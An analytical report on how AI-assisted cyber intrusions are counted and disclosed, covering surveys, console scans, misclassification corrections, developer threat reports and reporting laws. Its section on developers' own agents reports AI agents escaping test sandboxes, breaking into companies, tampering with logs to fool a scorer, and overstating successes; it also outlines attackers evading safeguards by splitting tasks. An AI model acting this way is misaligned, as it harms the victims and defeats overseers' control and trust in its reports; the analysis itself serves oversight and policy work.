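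Beaumont also argued from his own work as an incident responder. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that responders keep finding the same entry methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He was right that the paper hadn't shown otherwise, but systems like Jadepuffer have since made his broader claim outdated. Entry methods are also weak evidence about whether AI was used, because an agent can log in with a stolen password as easily as a person can.

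### The claim that AI was linked to 84% of ransomware

On 14 October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* publicised a figure from Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control who can log in. According to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026), Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organizations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. The respondents themselves judged whether AI had played a part. "Linked" covered any attack that "weaponized AI in some way", in the words of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*.

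The headline refers to 84% of attacks, but the article's first sentence refers to attacks on 84% of the victims surveyed. The difference matters because 69% of the organizations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them had exactly one attack that involved AI. AI would then have affected 84% of the victims but only 28% of the attacks (84 of 300).

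Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, the headline figure, so Semperis may have reached it by adding them. That would be correct only if no respondent belonged to both groups. If everyone in the 40% was also in the 44%, the combined share would be 44%.

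Respondents had a better chance of knowing whether attackers had exploited their company's AI systems than whether the attackers had used AI of their own, because a company can inspect the logs of its own systems. But exploiting a victim's AI system doesn't always make an intrusion AI-assisted. A model does part of the work when an attacker tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over files, but not when the attacker simply copies customer records from a badly secured chatbot database.

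The survey indicates that most of these ransomware victims believed AI was involved somehow. Nobody checked those beliefs against forensic evidence. The sample also excludes organizations that stopped every attack, so the result can't be applied to organizations in general.

### Counting attackers' consoles

Some researchers look for the attackers' tools instead of asking victims. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 as a free program for testing an organization's defences, and its creator says it was meant only for authorised tests. Users control its AI agents through a web page called a console, which many leave visible to anyone on the internet. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that in November Censys found 1,465 hosts (internet-connected computers) with exposed ARTEX consoles. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which one or two operators might have set up. That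 leaves about 815 deployments that look distinct.

Poireault lists three campaigns reported by then to have used ARTEX. CrowdStrike had tied it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, Microsoft to a large compromise affecting customers of the IT software company ConnectWise, and India's computer emergency team to attacks on financial and cryptocurrency businesses. Several factors could explain why 815 deployments would produce so few reports. One campaign can involve many consoles and many victims. Investigators may see the intrusion without identifying the tool, since it leaves no copy of itself on the victim's machines. A victim or its responder may also recognise ARTEX and say nothing publicly.

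But the number of consoles isn't the number of intrusions. Security researchers install tools like ARTEX to study them, and companies hire testers to attack their own systems with them. Some owners may install the program and never use it. Censys found that 155 of the hosts, or 10.6%, also ran something else that it classes as a threat. That makes malicious use more likely on those hosts, though professional testers use some of the same software. Conversely, one console could have run hundreds of successful intrusions, and the scan would count it once. The agents' records wouldn't provide a reliable count either, because the agents sometimes record successes that never happened.

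The number of consoles found depends heavily on the counting method. The security company Intezer later used internet scan data from 1 June to 24 November and found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the creator removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, The Hacker News reports. This cumulative total counts a console again each time it moves to a new address, and half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. An operator who moved a console every eight days after the removal would have added about six to the total by 24 November. The figure closest to Censys's is the about 4,200 consoles that were online in the final week.

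Even 4,200 would be nearly three times the Censys figure from a few weeks earlier, although the two companies' methods may differ. Intezer's own counts also rose, from fewer than ten new consoles per week in August to between 900 and 1,300 per week after the removal. Interest in the tool grew quickly, but how much of it led to intrusions is unknown, because publicity attracts curious people as well as criminals. The scans also miss consoles that their owners keep off the public internet, as careful attackers presumably do.

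### Correcting for mistaken labels

Suppose investigators examine 1,000 intrusions, of which 600 are AI-assisted. They recognise AI in 30% of those, or 180. They also wrongly identify AI in 5% of the other 400, or 20. They therefore report 200 intrusions, or 20%, as AI-assisted, when the true share is 60%.

The next year, nothing changes except that investigators improve, doubling the recognition rate to 60%. They now correctly label 360 of the 600 intrusions and still mislabel 20 others, so the reports show 380, or 38%. AI-assisted attacks appear to have nearly doubled, though their number hasn't changed.

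CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). The attacks may well have doubled, since models had improved a great deal, but better recognition of AI use could alone produce an increase of that size. Interpreting the figure therefore requires an estimate of how recognition changed over the same year.

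If researchers know how often investigators make each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the reports. The observed share consists of the AI-assisted intrusions that investigators recognise and the other intrusions that they mislabel:

observed share = true share × recognition rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recognition rate − false-positive rate)

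The estimate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.60 for the first year and (0.38 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60 for the second. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs the recognition rate from the same year as the reports. A researcher who applied the first year's 30% to the second year's reports would get a share of 132%, which is impossible. A smaller change in recognition would produce an error that is harder to notice. Even in the first year, if the true recognition rate could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, the corrected share could range from 75% to 50%.

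Small samples make this worse, so when recognition is poor, a correction needs many reports to be useful. If investigators had examined only 200 intrusions and labelled 40 of them as AI-assisted, the observed 20% would have a sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.25 makes that margin four times as wide, so the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%.

If investigators are equally likely to label an intrusion AI-assisted whether or not it was, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. This could happen in a survey where respondents guess. If 60% of them blame AI whatever the attacker did, the result will be 60% even if no attacker used AI.

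False positives matter most for the rarest attacks, including those that agents run by themselves. Suppose agents carried out 20 of 1,000 intrusions. If investigators still recognised 30% of these and mislabelled 5% of the others, they would correctly identify 6 and mislabel 49, so only 6 of the 55 cases they attributed to agents would be real. If agent-run intrusions doubled to 40, that total would rise only to 60. If investigators demanded stronger evidence and mislabelled just 0.5% of the other intrusions, while still recognising 30% of the real ones, the same doubling would raise the count from about 11 to 17. Stricter evidence would probably make them miss some real cases, but missing a few would be worth it for a count that rises more clearly when agent-run intrusions increase.

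Researchers can estimate these rates only from intrusions where another source, such as an attacker's exposed server, shows whether AI was used. Attackers who leave servers exposed are probably careless in other ways, so investigators may recognise their AI use more often than average. Suppose investigators recognised AI in half of these cases but in only 30% of all AI-assisted intrusions. Applying the 50% rate to the first year's reports would give an estimated share of 33%, little more than half the real figure.

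## What AI developers see and what they report

An AI developer that runs its own model for users can read what an attacker asked the model to do, so it can often learn things about an intrusion that the victim can't. Developers have published some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted intrusions, but they choose which cases to publish and often don't know how an attack ended. American law doesn't require them to report ordinary intrusions.

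### The attacker's side of the conversation

When someone uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, every prompt and reply passes through those computers. An agent reveals more than a chat does because it must send the model the result of each command before the model can choose the next one. The developer may therefore see the victim's server names, the passwords the agent found and samples of the stolen records.

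The developer also has the account's email address, payment details and IP addresses, which can link a user to attacks elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) banned one cluster of accounts in which someone had signed up for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Attackers sometimes describe their own organization. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports.

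AI developers can't read all of their users' traffic, so they rely on software to flag suspicious accounts for their investigators. Attackers can delay detection. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the attackers posed as security testers and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

A developer's account records may also point to an innocent customer whose API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, were stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys, with requests mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

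A developer often can't tell whether an intrusion succeeded. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated its successes, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. ARTEX's agents also overstate their successes. If the attacker only asks for malware, the developer won't see anyone use it.

Attackers also use models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers and scammers who appeared to use several models. If an attacker plans an intrusion with one company's model and writes the malware with another's, each company sees only part of the work, and both may count the same intrusion.

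### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer can't see the prompts and has no account to ban. If the attacker rents the same model from a hosting company, that company could look for misuse, but it may not employ anyone to do so.

Open-weight models are good enough for serious security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model when a hosted model refuses their requests.

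Such switching would distort any trend based on developers' reports. Suppose attackers carry out 600 intrusions a year with hosted models and 400 with open-weight ones, and developers catch a quarter of those using hosted models, or 150. If a third of the hosted intrusions move to open-weight models and developers still catch a quarter of the rest, they will catch only 100. Their count falls by a third, although the total is still 1,000. Stricter safeguards could cause this shift, and the lower count would then look like proof that the safeguards had worked.

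### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic didn't name them. It said it had banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with partners, but didn't mention telling the victims.

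The espionage case followed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organizations and that the company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Counting all 30 as intrusions would overstate the number several times over. Anthropic said it had notified affected organizations "as appropriate" but did not say how many.

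Some security practitioners were sceptical of Anthropic's claims, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Anthropic's report gave them little to check, since it contained no internet addresses or malware samples that a company could search for in its own logs.

Anthropic's largest dataset, which Guru and colleagues analysed in June 2026, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts for which investigators lacked enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts in the dataset (560) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

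The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores combine the user's profile, the help the model gave and the actual or potential damage, so an account can score highly without a successful intrusion. The rise suggests that attackers were asking for more dangerous help, but it doesn't show how many more organizations they broke into.

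The September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives figures for individual operations:

| Operation | Targets | Successful intrusions described |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organizations | Email stolen from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organizations | An education company and a retailer; citizens' records taken from a government agency |
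| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | No total for the 30; one AI vendor compromised earlier |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 organizations | At least 14 |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | No total | Several, including a software provider through which they took data from about 200 of its customers |

These figures can't be added up to give a total number of intrusions. The political hacker got into a third of the targets, while the Chinese-speaking group's described successes come to about 6% of its targets, so there is no standard ratio for converting targets into intrusions. The breach of the software provider could count as one intrusion or as about 200. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so they can't be scaled up to estimate a total. The cases end in August 2026, before the surge in October.

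Anthropic still didn't name the victims, though it said it had contacted those attacked by ShinyHunters. Unlike the 2025 espionage report, this report lists the attackers' internet addresses and names their malware, so defenders can check at least part of it. Even so, The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

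OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). That total combines malicious cyber activity with scams, propaganda and surveillance by authoritarian governments, so it could rise even if intrusions did not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies, of which three cover scams, four cover covert influence operations and one covers "virtual targeting". OpenAI shares its findings with partners "where appropriate", so it is unclear whether victims hear about them.

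Google announced in May 2026 that it had caught hackers using AI to break into computers (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). Unlike most developers, Google can also see intrusions from the victim's side, because it owns the incident responder Mandiant. Microsoft has a similar view through its security software.

In July 2026 Microsoft described a campaign it called CaptiveCrunch, which stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi. Anthropic's September report attributes the same method to the Russian espionage group that had used Claude. Anyone adding up the two companies' reports could count the campaign twice.

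### Intrusions by developers' own agents

In 2026, several developers' models broke into other companies' systems during tests run by the developers or their contractors. Most of these intrusions took months to become public, even though they should be the easiest kind for a developer to detect, since the developer has the agent's full record and no attacker is hiding behind a false account.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. It had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but didn't know which model the agent used or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

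On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved. An internal alert on 19 July led it to discover their involvement the next day, and it went public on 21 July.

That prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found intrusions into three organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the review had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

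| Developer | When the intrusions happened | Who found them | When they became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 8 to 10 days until OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic | 30 July | Over three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic | September | Eight months |
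| Meta | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Not given | September | Four months |

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Meta's case, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it to other outlets, including CNN (Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a press report in which Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

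In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from tests, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. That warning now looks justified, because Google's model had already broken into three companies by then.

The full number is still uncertain. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have identified further incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions an account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers, but those are cases of misaligned behaviour, and most may not involve a break-in at another company.

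OpenAI gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to examine only activity from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. Forlini adds that OpenAI's own report omits the agents' prompt and all the code that Hugging Face published. Anthropic has given METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

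### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify under SB 53, and New York's definition is nearly the same:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, after a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.
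- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

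Consider how these laws would treat an ordinary theft. A criminal directs a hosted AI agent into the network of an online shop that sells in California, New York and Europe, and copies the names, addresses and card numbers of 200,000 customers. Nobody is hurt, and the theft costs $5 million. The developer finds the transcripts and bans the account. The shop would have to notify its customers, but the developer's duties are different:

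| Law or bill | Developers covered | Deadline | Must the developer report the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | No |
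| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Possibly |
| US bill on dangerous model behaviour | AI companies | Not yet settled | Probably not, because the model did what its user asked |
| US Senate "duty of care" proposal | AI companies | None for incidents | No; it concerns evidence of precautions |

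The American thresholds would exclude far worse attacks too. If a person directed an agent to encrypt a hospital's systems and one patient died as a result, SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report. The developer wouldn't have lost control of the model, nobody would have gained access to its weights, and the death toll would be below the catastrophic threshold.

SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KQED. One could perhaps argue that it was the fourth kind of incident, because METR and Redwood later found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. But the agents did so mainly to fool the test's automatic scorer, and a regulator would also have to show that the tampering materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

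A lawyer could argue that the EU's AI Act covers the theft, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the Act includes incidents that an AI system causes indirectly. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, but sets no threshold for how many stolen records make a breach serious. Most leading developers have signed the code, but Meta refused.

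The Act also exempts testing before a model's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a closed test that accidentally reaches a real company counts as real-world testing.

Even legally required reports may not reach the people who most need them. SB 53 reports go to the state's emergency services office and stay confidential. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify an organization attacked by its model. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling for federal disclosure requirements for tests of the most advanced models.

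### Why developers publish anyway

A report about a foiled attack is good publicity for an AI developer because it shows that the model is capable enough for skilled hackers to want and that the company is watching for them. In its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence, and said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the attack. Both statements may be true, but they also promote Claude. A developer has much less reason to disclose an attack that it noticed only after the data was stolen, or to publish an estimate of how many attacks it misses.

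First accounts can also favour the company that writes them. In July, Anthropic described its three testing incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who had used the July post to classify the incidents would have had to reclassify them.

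Disclosure also exposes a company to legal risk. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and said that it may have broken state and federal law, Dempsey reports. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and California's did the same in September. Staying silent is legally risky too, but only if someone finds out. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety by concealing known dangers, as Merken and Scarcella point out.

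OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion, hired forensic specialists and gone to the police, so OpenAI could easily have been exposed if it had kept quiet. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because at least two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But Anthropic looked for the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement, when the subject was already in the news.

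When the attacker is an outsider, the developer can present itself as having stopped the crime, though the victim may see it as the company whose product carried it out. Telling a victim which AI model was used against it gives that victim someone to sue. Developers have a good reason to keep victims' names out of public reports, since many victims would want privacy, but that doesn't explain why developers are so vague about how many victims they have told.

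## What a reliable reporting system would need

The official forms for reporting intrusions have little space to describe attackers' use of AI. Agencies could easily add a question about it, but many victims couldn't answer it. The resulting figures would be reliable only if investigators also examined a random sample of cases and someone compared victims' reports with AI developers' records. Parts of such a system already exist in aviation, car safety and medicine, with mixed results.

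### What the forms ask

CISA's 2026 draft of its voluntary reporting form, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, has no question about AI. For the type of incident, reporters choose from malware, human or technology errors, hacking, social engineering, misuse of assets and "other". If an AI agent cracked a password and copied a database, the incident would go under hacking, as it would if a person had done it. Reporters can give the attacker's name and identifying details in an optional section on attribution, and attach logs or outside analysis in another. A victim could mention AI in either section, but the form has no prompt to do so, and CISA would have to search the free text to count the mentions.

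The question on attackers' techniques is more promising. Reporters can answer it using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Its Resource Development category covers what attackers acquire before an attack and includes an entry called "Artificial Intelligence". A reporter could tick that entry if the form displays the full catalogue. The form also has a simpler option that lists only the broad categories. A tick for Resource Development in that list could equally mean that the attacker had bought a stolen certificate.

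MITRE warns that much of this activity happens where victims can't see it. It also sometimes accepts indirect evidence. For example, it lists LazyWiper, a data-destroying program, as probably AI-written because the comments in its code make no sense.

The catalogue keeps changing. Version 19 added "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to the security company SCYTHE. Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026 with further AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). If reporters tick more AI entries in 2027 than in 2026, these additions could be one reason.

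The form CISA launched on 9 November 2026 has much the same incident types as the draft and also uses ATT&CK terms. News accounts of the launch don't mention a question about AI. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering information (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The draft let reporters upload malware directly, but they now have to send it through a separate form after filing the report. A busy victim may skip that step, even though malware that contacts an AI model is some of the best evidence of AI use a victim can have.

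European forms also lack a specific place to record AI use. The EU's standard form for financial firms under DORA has a field for the attacker's techniques, with options such as social engineering, identity theft and supply-chain attack, but firms would have to report AI use under "other".

CISA could fit an AI question into its draft without redesigning it. Several questions already accept "unknown at this time" as an answer, reporters can file a supplemental report under the same incident number, and a law firm or incident responder can file for the victim. But the draft lists 25 ways a victim may have discovered evidence of the attack, from antivirus software to disclosure by the attacker, and none is a warning from an AI developer. A victim warned by Anthropic or OpenAI would probably choose "unrelated 3rd party".

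### Reporting in other industries

American aviation has persuaded people to report their own mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of unsafe events to NASA, which acts as a third party between them and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Unlike the FAA, NASA can't fine them or suspend their licences. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than two million since 1976. NASA has used the reports to send 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could fix the problems.

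The main incentive is a waiver. The FAA won't fine or suspend someone for a violation if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the person has had no other violation in the past five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace is better off reporting it, even if nobody else noticed, because the penalty can be waived for pilots who report. CIRCIA's safe harbour is weaker because it protects the report but doesn't excuse any security failure that let the intruder in. Congress could copy the waiver for regulators' fines, but the lawsuits companies fear come mostly from customers and shareholders, and regulators can't waive those.

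NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to clarify details, and they combine several accounts of one event into a single record. They then remove the names and destroy the original reports. NASA can do this because it wants to find hazards and doesn't need to know who reported them. An agency that wanted to compare a hospital's report with an AI developer's records would have to keep the hospital's name.

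The number of reports NASA receives is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset, which they aren't. Pilots decide whether to report, so the total also depends on how many of them know about the waiver and think they may need it.

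Organizations can report that a technology was involved in an incident without determining whether it caused the incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the agency if the vehicle's automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and they don't have to decide whether the system was to blame. A form for intrusions could similarly require organizations to say whether investigators found a program that contacts an AI model, instead of whether AI made the attack succeed.

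However, NHTSA's data can make careful companies look dangerous. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than an equally safe one that relies on customers' complaints. Likewise, a company that keeps good logs would report more intrusions than an equally secure one that doesn't. Manufacturers also don't have to say how far their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the data alone. In June 2025 NHTSA changed which crashes must be reported, which makes it harder to compare later figures with earlier ones.

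Medical device reporting shows that a large number of reports doesn't make a system reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million reports a year of suspected injuries, deaths and malfunctions. It says these can't be used to establish how often a problem occurs, because many problems go unreported and nobody knows how often people use each device. In 1986 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the agency, and that serious ones were less likely to be reported. The public record was also incomplete, because until 2019 the agency let some manufacturers file summaries that didn't appear in its main public database. Those summaries covered about 5.7 million incidents.

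### Proposals for reform

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a strategy against cyberattacks, recommended a bureau of cyber statistics. A 2021 Senate bill would have created one and required incident responders and cyber insurers to send it data regularly, but the bill didn't become law. Supporters of the idea could make more of the fact that American law already forbids statistical agencies to use confidential survey answers for enforcement, and that an official who discloses them can go to prison. A company may trust that existing protection more than a new promise from an agency that works closely with regulators and the police.

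A review board, by contrast, studies a few intrusions in depth. The US Cyber Safety Review Board started work in 2022 and published three reports, one of which found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It had no power to demand documents. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A new board would need subpoena powers and enough legal independence to survive an investigation that embarrassed the government or a large company. Even then, three reports in three years would be too few to show a trend, though they could explain how attacks work.

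Other proposals start from harm caused by AI. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and listed what every report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm and technical data about the AI system. A shared vocabulary would help if AI developers filed the reports, but a hacked company usually can't describe the AI system because it belonged to the attacker.

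Industry mostly wants fewer forms. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reviewed more than 50 federal reporting requirements and recommended a common definition and timeline, a model form and a single portal, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting*. Three years later, industry representatives told a GAO panel that a credit union might have to report one incident within 72 hours to its regulator, 24 to 72 hours under CIRCIA and four business days under the SEC's rule, each with its own definition. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of the panel, notes that power companies can already use one Department of Energy form to satisfy two sets of rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA.

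A single portal would help both the companies that file reports and the analysts who count intrusions. If a hospital's reports to three agencies carry the same incident number, analysts can tell that they describe one attack. But a common form could lose information if it includes only the questions that every agency needs answered. No agency currently needs to know whether an attacker used AI, so such a form would leave that question out.

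Congress is still debating whether to add rules. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison said he wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before writing new ones, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. He pointed out that fraud, theft and unauthorised access are already illegal. Those laws let prosecutors punish hackers, but they don't require victims to tell anyone, so they can't be used to count intrusions. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the same hearing that without CIRCIA, incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way". GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts saw fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges.

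### A narrow duty to report

A duty to report means fewer intrusions go unreported because victims decided they weren't worth reporting. It should cover only serious intrusions and require victims to answer few questions, so that CISA can read the answers. But if the threshold is too high, there will be no incidents to count. American power companies report attacks on the grid's control systems under a standard called CIP-008-6. According to Ampyx Cyber, they filed 16 reports in the standard's first four years, and none met the definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". Perhaps no attacker got that far, but a count that stays at zero can't show whether attackers are getting closer.

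CIRCIA's proposed reporting threshold depends mainly on harm. Adding intrusions in which the attacker gained administrator control of a network, whether or not damage followed, would help track AI agents. The rule would then cover an agent that took over a water utility's network and left without breaking anything. Investigators can often confirm administrator control from logs, while estimates of damage take longer and are easier to dispute.

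This would mean more reports, and the industries that objected to CIRCIA's scope would object to it too. CISA could compensate by exempting more small organizations and surveying a random sample of them each year. The sample would have to be large, because only about 1% of the businesses in the British government's survey had suffered ransomware. At that rate, finding 200 victims would take about 20,000 interviews.

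### Safe harbours and the 2015 law

A safe harbour is meant to stop lawyers from keeping useful findings out of reports. The one in CIRCIA covers the report and documents that a company creates solely to prepare it. It would also need to cover follow-up calls and anything government investigators write about the case.

People suing the company would object most, because a government investigation might be the only good account of what went wrong and they couldn't use it. They would be no worse off if the investigation would never have happened otherwise. But a company might commission less work of its own once the government had agreed to investigate. Congress could limit the problem by requiring companies to preserve the raw evidence for anyone entitled to it.

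Congress has struggled to keep even an existing safe harbour in force. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical evidence of threats, such as an attacker's internet addresses and methods, with each other or the government. An AI developer can rely on it to warn a victim or send an attacker's methods to the agency CISA, even where other laws restrict what the developer may disclose.

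The cybersecurity information-sharing law has lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Its latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protection extended until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have cited AI threats in asking for a ten-year renewal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

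The Trump administration also wants a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held out for a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 8 December House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend the law to 19 March.

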